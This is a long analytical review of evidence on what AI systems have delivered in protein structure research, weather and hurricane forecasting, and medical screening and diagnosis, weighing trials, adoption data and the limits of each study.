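Mohnen and Gans acknowledge that part of the decline in first structures began before AlphaFold 2. Their 41% figure is also compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total, because scientists could have moved from proteins with poor predictions to proteins with good ones without doing more experiments overall.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They found that the share of structures that came from a new group of proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold 2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in work that cited AlphaFold and in proteins with confident predictions.

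The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of novelty. Sun and colleagues group proteins whose sequences are at least 70% identical, so a protein that is 50% identical to a solved one can count as novel. Mohnen and Gans would treat that protein as close to existing knowledge, and they note that proteins sharing more than 30% of their sequence almost always have the same fold. AlphaFold may therefore have helped scientists study proteins moderately different from those already solved, while making the least familiar proteins less attractive to study. I find Mohnen and Gans more convincing on the least familiar proteins because they measure distance directly, whereas Sun and colleagues' 4.4-point estimate assumes the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line. The question also matters for later AI systems, which will train on the structures scientists choose to determine.

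The Innovation Growth Lab study (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) traces AlphaFold 2's influence furthest towards products. It compared work that built on AlphaFold 2 with ordinary structural biology and with other recent advances in the field, and matched researchers with similar prior records. The summary links 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2. The detailed count is larger, with about 41,000 papers citing its core papers directly and 640,000 connected through a chain of citations. Most of the scientists who wrote these papers may never have opened an AlphaFold structure, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson call the measure a signal of exposure.

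Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimental structures than the baseline, but published only 2.5% more papers. Hill and Stein see no rise in the total number of structures, so some of the 45–49% difference may reflect which researchers adopted the tool. Patents were 23–34% more likely to cite AlphaFold-linked work than ordinary structural biology, a margin similar to that for other recent advances. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite AlphaFold-linked work, but researchers and laboratories that used AlphaFold 2 saw no significant increase in clinical citations across their work. Only 267 of the papers that cited AlphaFold 2 directly were clinical publications.

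Protein structure prediction has shown no clear effect on early drug research so far. When Hill and Stein repeated their comparison with laboratory tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, they found no significant shift towards the newly predicted proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and the public data omit much of what drug companies do. Hill and Stein's explanation is that a structure alone is not enough to start a drug project, because researchers first need to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. Research on those questions has increased, so drug research may follow.

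AlphaFold 2 has reached the third level of evidence, use in practice. Of the experimental structures deposited in 2024, 20.5% came with papers that cited it. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) also finds that AlphaFold 2 helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish in top journals. Citations in patents and clinical articles suggest that the work is moving towards applications, but they are not evidence of outcomes. Laboratory tests have confirmed ESMFold2's designed binders, but most of its atlas still consists of untested predictions.

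### Would others have solved it without DeepMind?

An academic system called RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy within months. Its developers, in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, published *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* in July 2021, the same month as DeepMind's paper. Baker's team had seen DeepMind present its results at CASP14 and then explored networks based on related ideas, so the two discoveries were not independent and do not count as one of Merton's multiples. Baker's group had come second at CASP14, with a total score of 92.1 against AlphaFold 2's 244.0. RoseTTAFold shows how quickly a good laboratory could catch up once it knew that the problem was soluble and roughly how, but not how long it would have taken to find that out itself.

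The data and methods behind AlphaFold2 were available to everyone. Biologists had been building the Protein Data Bank for about half a century, and at $100,000 each, its 130,000 unique structures would cost some $13 billion to determine again. Sequence databases were growing fast, the evolutionary method was a decade old, and research on language models had already described attention. Other groups were also using neural networks by 2018, when the first AlphaFold won its contest by a smaller margin than AlphaFold2 later did. *Before and after AlphaFold2*, a review of the field, gives the first AlphaFold's score on the harder targets as 68.3, against 48.2 for the runner-up.

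Yet DeepMind was responsible for both big jumps in accuracy, after many years of slow progress by everyone else. My guess is that without DeepMind, the field would have reached similar accuracy two to five years later, and might have taken longer to publish predictions for every known protein. If so, DeepMind contributed a few extra years of the research that those structures make possible. The archive contributed much more, since neither AlphaFold nor RoseTTAFold could have learned to predict structures without it.

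AlphaFold 2 also drew on general AI research, because attention and BERT's masked-prediction training task came from work on language. But those language models were tiny by today's standards, so a limit on the largest training runs would not have prevented AlphaFold 2 from using these techniques. A pause could still delay a future narrow system if it needed a technique that emerged only from work on larger general models.

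## What has machine-learned weather forecasting delivered?

Learned weather models have built up a substantial public record since 2022 because anyone can check a forecast within days, whereas experimenters may take years to check a predicted protein structure. On many measures, these models now beat the physics-based models that weather agencies have relied on for decades, though they still depend on the physics-based models for much of their data.

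### From equations to learned forecasts

Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, describes the conventional forecasting method of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the usual standard of comparison. Forecasters first gather observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. These leave large gaps, so a procedure called *data assimilation* combines them with a recent forecast to produce the *analysis*, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere on a grid. A supercomputer then applies the equations for motion, heat and moisture to every grid cell to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches day 10 or 15.

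A learned model replaces this last calculation with a neural network. The network takes the analyses for now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. That prediction becomes the newest input for the next run, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Some models use 12-hour steps instead. The network trains on past weather, mostly from *reanalysis*, a record that ECMWF and others make by running one modern assimilation system over decades of old observations. Google trained its current model, WeatherNext 3, on reanalysis going back to 1959 (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*).

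Most of the computing happens during training, so each forecast needs very little. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that a 15-day forecast takes under a minute on one of the company's specialised chips.

### Why forecasters run many forecasts

Small errors in the analysis grow, so a single forecast can be wrong without showing how uncertain it is. Forecasters therefore run an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts called members, and use the share of members in which an event happens as its probability. A physics-based ensemble starts each member from a slightly different atmospheric state. WeatherNext 3 makes its 64 members differ by injecting random noise into the network.

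The average of an ensemble can be misleading. When Typhoon Bualoi formed in 2025, the members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble split into separate clusters a few days ahead, and the average position could fall between them, where few members put the storm. Small ensembles can also miss extremes. If an event has a 1% chance, a perfectly calibrated 50-member ensemble will miss it about 60% of the time, whereas around ten members of a 1,000-member ensemble will include it. Google DeepMind began running 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone in 2026, which would take a great deal of computing power with a physics-based model.

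Developers often train and test ensembles with the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

*CRPS = average distance from members to the outcome − half the average distance between two members*

A lower CRPS is better. If the temperature turns out to be 20°C, and half the members predicted 18°C and half 22°C, the average distance to the outcome is 2 and the average distance between two randomly drawn members is also 2. Subtracting half the second number from the first gives a score of 1. If every member had predicted 22°C, the score would be 2. The first ensemble scores better because its spread reflects the uncertainty in the forecast, even though every member of both ensembles is off by two degrees.

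### From GraphCast to WeatherNext 3

*GraphCast* (2022) introduced a Google DeepMind model that made single forecasts up to ten days ahead. It beat the most accurate operational single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a particular quantity to predict. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report that GenCast, which produces ensembles of forecasts, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. These percentages do not measure how large the improvements were. Both results came from the developers, who tested the models on past weather.

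ECMWF has since put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily use beside its physics-based one. It began with single forecasts in February 2025 and added a 51-member ensemble in July. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models for measures such as surface temperature. It still considered its physics-based ensemble indispensable for fine detail, because that ensemble had a resolution of 9 km, compared with 31 km for AIFS. The second version of AIFS, released in May 2026, also forecasts ocean waves. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports errors in wave height about 10% smaller than the physics-based model's. With that upgrade, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and three other outside models.

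WeatherNext 3 followed in September 2026 with a resolution of about 11 km for surface weather and a new forecast every hour. Rasp and colleagues compared it with the new AIFS ensemble on live forecasts in July and August, and found that WeatherNext 3's errors were about 10% lower for conditions above the surface in the first week of the forecast. The test was run by Google and lasted only six weeks. Over the whole of 2024, WeatherNext 3 improved on WeatherNext 2 by about 5% on similar measures, so its forecasts were as accurate as those the older model issued six hours later. Google made this gain in little more than one year, while at the traditional rate of about one day of lead time per decade it would have taken roughly two and a half years.

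### Hurricane forecasts

The strongest evidence comes from hurricanes, because the US National Hurricane Center publishes an official comparison of forecasts after each season. Its analysts reconstruct where each storm went and how strong it was, then score every forecast against that record. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 season, the first in which the centre used AI-based models in real time. The table gives average errors in predicted position, converted to kilometres. Each row compares forecasts for the same storms and times.

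| Basin and lead time | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | ECMWF physics model | US global physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 3 days | 151 | 123 | 190 | 238 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 312 | 321 | 323 | 671 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 97 | 84 | 131 | 145 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 207 | 162 | 252 | 295 |

For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, DeepMind's average error was 35% smaller than that of ECMWF's physics model and 18% smaller than the official forecast's. The advantage disappeared by day five, although that comparison used only 59 forecasts. The model was not yet available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific.

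DeepMind's model did less well at predicting intensity, the storm's maximum wind speed. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, its average error was 27 km/h, the same as the official forecast's. In the eastern Pacific its error was 24 km/h, compared with 19 km/h for the official forecast and 22 km/h for one of the specialised physics-based hurricane models.

The official column does not show how well people would have done without AI, because forecasters began using AI models as guidance during the season, according to the National Weather Service. Comparing official forecasts with those of earlier years only partly solves this problem. In the eastern Pacific, the official three-day error was 32% below its 2020–2024 average, but a simple method that uses only past storms and the current storm's motion also did 12% better than usual, which suggests that the storms were easier to predict. In the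 Atlantic, the official error fell by 5%.

Adding the model to a forecast that combines several models is a more direct way to estimate its contribution. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the scientific paper on DeepMind's system, reports that this substantially improved a weighted average of models. It also finds that the system had a lead-time advantage of a day or more over leading operational models in forecasting the track, intensity and size of storms in 2023–2025. A one-day advantage makes a three-day forecast as good as a two-day forecast used to be, which the paper compares to a decade of earlier progress.

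Official figures for 2026 are not yet out. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026), published in September, gives preliminary data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre. In those data, DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts of any public model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, and it also beat the official forecasts. The following month, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. Conventional models had at first predicted a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's had pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Isaias is only one storm, and people retell the successes more often than the misses, but this result fits the season's averages. Other developers' AI models have not all done so well, and *New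 Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) stresses how much they differ.

It is much harder to establish whether the better forecasts have saved lives. A week before Hurricane Melissa devastated Jamaica in October 2025, models gave different paths for the storm, and DeepMind's correctly predicted both its path and its category 5 strength, according to WUSF (2025). Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the hurricane centre to warn people early. But Melissa still killed dozens, and nobody can observe how many would have died with a later warning. The warning system also worked well before the model was added. Nath and Palmer (2026), in *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, point out that four cyclones in the 1970s each killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people, whereas such storms now rarely kill more than a few dozen. That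 earlier progress came without learned models, and physics-based forecasts played a large part in it.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

The best evidence that machine-learned forecasts changed what people did comes from India. Many Indian farmers have no irrigation and must decide when to sow before they know when the summer rains will arrive. If they sow too early, a dry spell can kill the seedlings. In 2025 the Indian government texted forecasts of the monsoon's start to 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead.

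A team at the University of Chicago tested several AI models for this purpose. The best method blended AIFS, historical data and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with neural networks. The test was unusually hard because the monsoon reached southern India early and then stopped advancing for about 20 days. The blended forecast predicted the pause, and no conventional model did, according to an account that Human Progress republished.

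The same account describes a survey in which about a quarter of the farmers said they had changed their plans. If that share held for everyone who received the messages, that would be nine or ten million farmers. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* lists decisions such as buying more seed, switching crops or waiting to plant. But people who receive free advice may overstate how much they used it, and some farmers would have waited to plant anyway once they saw no rain. The survey also covers farmers' decisions rather than their harvests or incomes. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* cites research in which accurate forecasts raised yields and reduced costs, so a gain is plausible. Measuring it would require comparing the recipients with similar farmers who received no message.

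India had long-range monsoon forecasts before the AI ones. Precision Development, a non-profit that later designed the 2025 messages, describes a 2024 pilot that sent about 850,000 farmers in Telangana a forecast of the monsoon's start, made 40 days ahead by a researcher at a German climate institute. For those farmers, the AI forecasts should be compared with that forecast rather than with none. The 2025 programme clearly added scale and the prediction of the monsoon's pause. It needed cheap text messages and a government willing to send them as much as it needed the models.

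### What learned models still take from physics

Learned models depend on physics-based ones in two ways. Their training data come from assimilation, which uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations, and most also need a fresh analysis, also produced by assimilation, to start each forecast. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in 2026, the new analysis differed enough from the old one that the first version of AIFS had surface temperature errors up to 20% larger. Clare and colleagues fixed most of the problem by training the second version on some of the new data as well.

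The analysis is also slow to arrive. Rasp and colleagues explain that the latest one is always between 6 and 12 hours old, and that any bias in it passes to the learned model. WeatherNext 3 still starts from an analysis, but it partly avoids both problems by taking in hourly satellite images and learning directly from weather stations. The images give its rainfall forecasts a gain of two to three hours, which matters for fast-growing storms. ECMWF and others are developing models that go straight from observations to forecasts, but most such global models are either not yet in operation or less detailed than physics-based ones. Even if these models succeed, they will still need the satellites, balloons and weather stations.

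### Extremes, smoothing and rainfall

A learned model trains on few examples of rare events, and on none more extreme than those on record. Earlier studies found serious weaknesses in these models' forecasts of record-breaking weather and severe cyclones, and Nath and Palmer want stricter tests before public agencies adopt the models widely. Most of those studies tested models that make single forecasts, so *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ensemble models on 178 cyclones. Several members of the team work for the insurer AXA, and none work for the models' developers.

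FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data. Its advantage in CRPS was also greater near cyclones than over the whole globe, whereas learned models that did well only in ordinary weather would be expected to have a smaller advantage there. These results address much of the criticism about cyclone tracks. They are weaker evidence about unprecedented events, because cyclones are rare but the historical record contains thousands of them.

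However, FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, partly because the reanalysis data used to train them understates cyclone winds. Their ensembles still gave inaccurate estimates of forecast uncertainty. DeepMind's hurricane system also learns from observed storm strengths, which probably explains why it matched the official Atlantic intensity forecasts while a closely related model's general wind maps underestimated wind speeds.

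Smoothing is another cause. If a storm may go either north or south, a network trained to minimise average squared error scores best by predicting two faint storms or a blurred one in between. Training over many successive steps can make this worse, because uncertainty grows with each step. In tests of AIFS-like models, ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* found that leaving out the multi-step training kept most of the improvement in track and greatly reduced the underestimate of intensity. Ensemble models are less prone to smoothing, since each member can follow a single path. The second version of AIFS also produces less smooth single forecasts, but Clare and colleagues note that its more realistic air movements did not directly improve its scores. Developers who aim only for a good average score may therefore have little incentive to fix the problem.

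Rainfall is hard for learned models partly because the analysis represents it poorly. In 2025 ECMWF added physical limits to AIFS, such as preventing negative rainfall, and *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports a substantial improvement. WeatherNext 3 learns from satellite-based estimates of rain rather than from the analysis alone. Rasp and colleagues found that this cut short-range errors compared with earlier global ensembles. The reduction was up to 60% when measured against one of the satellite products used in training, up to 30% against American ground radar, and only 10% against rain gauges. The lower figures better indicate what users would notice, because the radar and gauges were not used directly in training. The team tested nothing heavier than moderate rain, 4 mm in six hours, and left extreme rainfall for later work, so these results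 do not show how well the model predicts the downpours that cause floods.

### Narrow systems in daily use

GraphCast, GenCast, AIFS and WeatherNext are all narrow systems, trained with far less compute than leading general models. Meteorologists often call models such as NeuralGCM hybrids because they combine physics with machine learning, but they count as narrow here since they contain no general model. The learned forecast was the decisive step in each advance, and it depended mainly on the physics-based analysis and the observations behind that analysis.

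These systems have firmly reached the "use in practice" level of the evidence ladder. Their live forecasts of real storms are also stronger confirmation than their scores on past weather. The Indian survey is a step towards evidence of outcomes, but it measured only reported decisions.

None of these systems needs a general model to produce its forecast. Researchers can use general models to write code and explain results, and may also have used them to design or improve the newest weather models. Such help would be hard to trace, because a network design performs the same whether a person or a general model suggested it. The forecasting record therefore shows how much narrow systems can do, but not whether general models helped build them.

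## Which AI systems have improved medical imaging and diagnosis?

Researchers have run randomized trials of narrow AI systems that read scans and, more recently, of general models that advise clinicians. The narrow systems help doctors find more cancers in routine screening. A general model improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans in Kenya, but a trial with nearly 10,000 patients found no clear effect on their health.

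### How software learns to read a scan

An image classifier learns from scans whose correct diagnosis is already known. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how software from the German company Vara was trained to read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The developers used more than two million images, each labelled normal, benign or malignant. The labels came from radiologists' reports and biopsies, and later screenings confirmed the normal ones. Radiologists also drew outlines on more than 200,000 images. The developers used this data to train a set of convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across an image so they can recognise a pattern wherever it appears.

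For a new examination, the software combines the scores of a woman's images, including earlier ones if she has any, into a single number between 0 and 1. The developers must choose a threshold above which the software raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cancers but produces more false alarms. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening finds, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, a sensitivity of 75% means screening finds 6 of them, and a specificity of 98.5% means about 15 healthy women have to come back for further tests.

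An *interval cancer* is a cancer that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. Radiologists missed some of these cancers on the scan, while others grew quickly afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, so their rate is a good check on whether a screening method finds the cancers likely to cause harm.

Screening programmes use classifiers in three main ways. In triage, the classifier's score determines how many radiologists read an examination. Classifiers can also mark suspicious areas for a radiologist to check, or act as an independent reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women.

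### The MASAI trial

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden, where radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether software could safely replace some of this reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a convolutional network that scores each examination from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

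The trial's results appeared in stages. The detection figures come from *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors, and the rest come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
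| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a breast cancer screening trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. The effect on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is less certain. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which matches the count, but the difference could be due to chance. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), though these numbers are also small.

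The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but the calculation counts every cancer found at screening as a success. In groups of about 53,000 women each, AI-supported reading found roughly 75 more cancers, while only 11 fewer came to light between screenings. Many of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found in a later round, and earlier treatment may help those women. Some might never have made anyone ill. Finding such cancers is called *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is reassuring because invasive cancers are the ones that can spread.

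The best-supported result is that the method saves radiologists time, and many Swedish regions have begun to use it. Newer versions of the software may add little. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared an old and a new version of one product on Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after radiologists found nothing at the last one.

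### PRAIM and the problem of choice

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, is much larger than MASAI but less conclusive. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites. Vara's software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when using AI.

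These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a convenient zoom. The AI group therefore contained more women who were obviously healthy. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. When the team learned of this, it dropped its original analysis and weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched in who read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. The researchers tested the method on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and got a difference of 0.8%. Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing the AI viewer, and the research team included Vara employees.

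A simple count supports the result. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 safety-net alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. The count may slightly overstate the software's benefit, since a radiologist who knows that it will flag suspicious scans may clear doubtful ones more readily.

Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry here than in MASAI. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never spread. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two or three years of follow-up to learn whether the rate of interval cancers fell.

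### Colonoscopy, and what happens when the AI is switched off

In colonoscopy, software analyses the live video and marks possible growths, including adenomas, which can become cancer. Its benefit is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 people in which AI raised this rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Detection of advanced growths, which are more dangerous, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. A randomised trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found no significant gain where doctors were already finding many adenomas. Current guidance recommends neither for nor against routine use.

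A Polish study raised the possibility that doctors get worse at finding adenomas without AI after they start using it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after their centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this only as an early signal, because the study was not randomized and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods.

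Researchers who replied accepted that the danger was plausible but disagreed about what to call it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors who can rely on a tool for one task may shift their attention to others, such as inspecting hidden parts of the bowel. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors answered in the same correspondence that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that if doctors in a trial's control group have already lost some skill through using AI elsewhere, the AI's benefit will look larger than it is.

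A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and had a rate of 36.3% afterwards, but adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of the gain between the periods before and after AI.

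The two studies are less contradictory than they look. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 11–47% in the Polish data, while for experienced Norwegian doctors the plausible range for polyps ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A modest loss of skill would fit both. (Yuichi Mori helped write both papers, so this is not a quarrel between rival camps.)

Doctors can also follow the software when it is wrong. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than that of real products, so the experiment shows that the risk exists but not how large it is in practice. Vara's safety net partly guards against this risk by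 letting the radiologist decide first.

In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, one narrow system correctly identified 87% of those with eye disease and 91% of those without it, with no specialist reading the images. Another, which alerts stroke teams to blocked arteries, helped doctors start removing clots about 11 minutes sooner. But hundreds of American hospitals adopted a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did, it missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

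### General models as advisers

The best evidence on general models comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. Without being asked, it suggests changes to the diagnosis or treatment, with a red alert for serious problems. In OpenAI and Penda's study of about 40,000 visits, physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it.

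In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The patients were spread unevenly across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial could not distinguish a modest benefit from none. In absolute terms, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

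The tool did improve the clinicians' work as judged by experts, who reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan in the AI group. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. One clinical officer also credited the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026).

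Better advice may have done little for patients because clinicians often didn't take it. Reviewers judged 92% of the red-alert responses they examined to be safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The reviewers thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so there was less room for improvement than in a worse-run clinic.

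Doctors had similar trouble in an American experiment that Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Patients who use chatbots on their own do not seem to fare better. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people who asked chatbots about medical scenarios made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary web search.

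Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan at a glance, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the Kenyan and American results. If it is right, a more accurate general model might not improve care unless clinicians learned when to trust it or let it act with less supervision.

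### Can general models read the images themselves?

General models have quickly become better at reading scans but still have clear weaknesses. Radiology's Last Exam is a set of difficult cases from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. On the first version, released in September 2025, radiologists got 83% right and the best general model about 30%. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on the second version, which tested 16 models on 200 cases in 2026. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, nearly matched the radiologists.

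The new version also scores confidence. A correct answer given with full confidence earns full points, an equally confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so the gap may be smaller now.

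Other tests suggest that finding things in the image is the main difficulty. *ABRA* (2026) had ten general models operate the software radiologists use to view scans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 on tasks that involved marking findings the test supplied, but 0.02 when it had to find them itself, where the best of the ten models scored 0.25. In *ClinEdge* (2026), Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan tested seven leading systems on 32 real patients in October and found that the models stopped reading an image at the first finding, which could leave a patient's second injury undetected. *ClinEdge* selected unusual cases, so it is a poor guide to ordinary ones.

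*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (November 2026) measures separately how well models read text and images. Its score is 1 when a model ranks every scan with a condition above every scan without it, and 0.5 when the model is guessing. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, scored 0.94 on written reports of CT scans but 0.73 on the scans themselves. Specialised mammography software scored about 0.93 on images in the Norwegian study. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and open models trail the best closed ones.

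Models built for medical images usually outperform general ones in their developers' own tests. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that no general model passed any of 70 mock papers from a British radiology examination, though the pass mark was stricter than the one human experts proposed. *ClinFusion* (2026) outscored Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro, on six of eight sets of image tests. Both specialised models are domain foundation models that can write reports on many kinds of image, so they are closer competitors to a general model than Transpara, which could not take a general radiology examination.

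ABRA's results also suggest that general models can use the viewer and write the report once they have the findings. If so, a narrow detector could supply those findings. The detector would make mistakes that were not in the answers ABRA supplied, so the combination would need its own clinical trial.

### Which gains have reached patients

Only some of these results come from routine care, and the narrow class produced most of those that do.

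| Use | Class of system | Gain in practice | Effect on patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Narrow | More cancers found, with 44% less reading in MASAI | Interval cancers no more than 18% higher; effect on deaths unknown |
| Colonoscopy | Narrow | More adenomas found, mostly small ones | Effect on cancer and deaths unknown |
| Stroke alerts | Narrow | Treatment about 11 minutes sooner | Trial too small to measure recovery |
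| Advice at Penda | General | Better notes and treatment plans | No clear change in treatment failure within 14 days |
| Reading varied scans | General | None shown; raw accuracy near radiologists' on one hard test | Unknown |

Two other AI systems, AMIE and MIRA, have kept pace with general practitioners, but only in simulated consultations.

None of the narrow systems has been shown to save lives either, and the trials that could show whether they do are large and slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported its interval cancer results in 2026. Hospital admissions and deaths were so rare at Penda that Agweyu and colleagues estimate a trial would need more than 100,000 patients, about as many as MASAI had, to detect a modest difference. Their own trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and was published a year later, when GPT-4o was several generations old.

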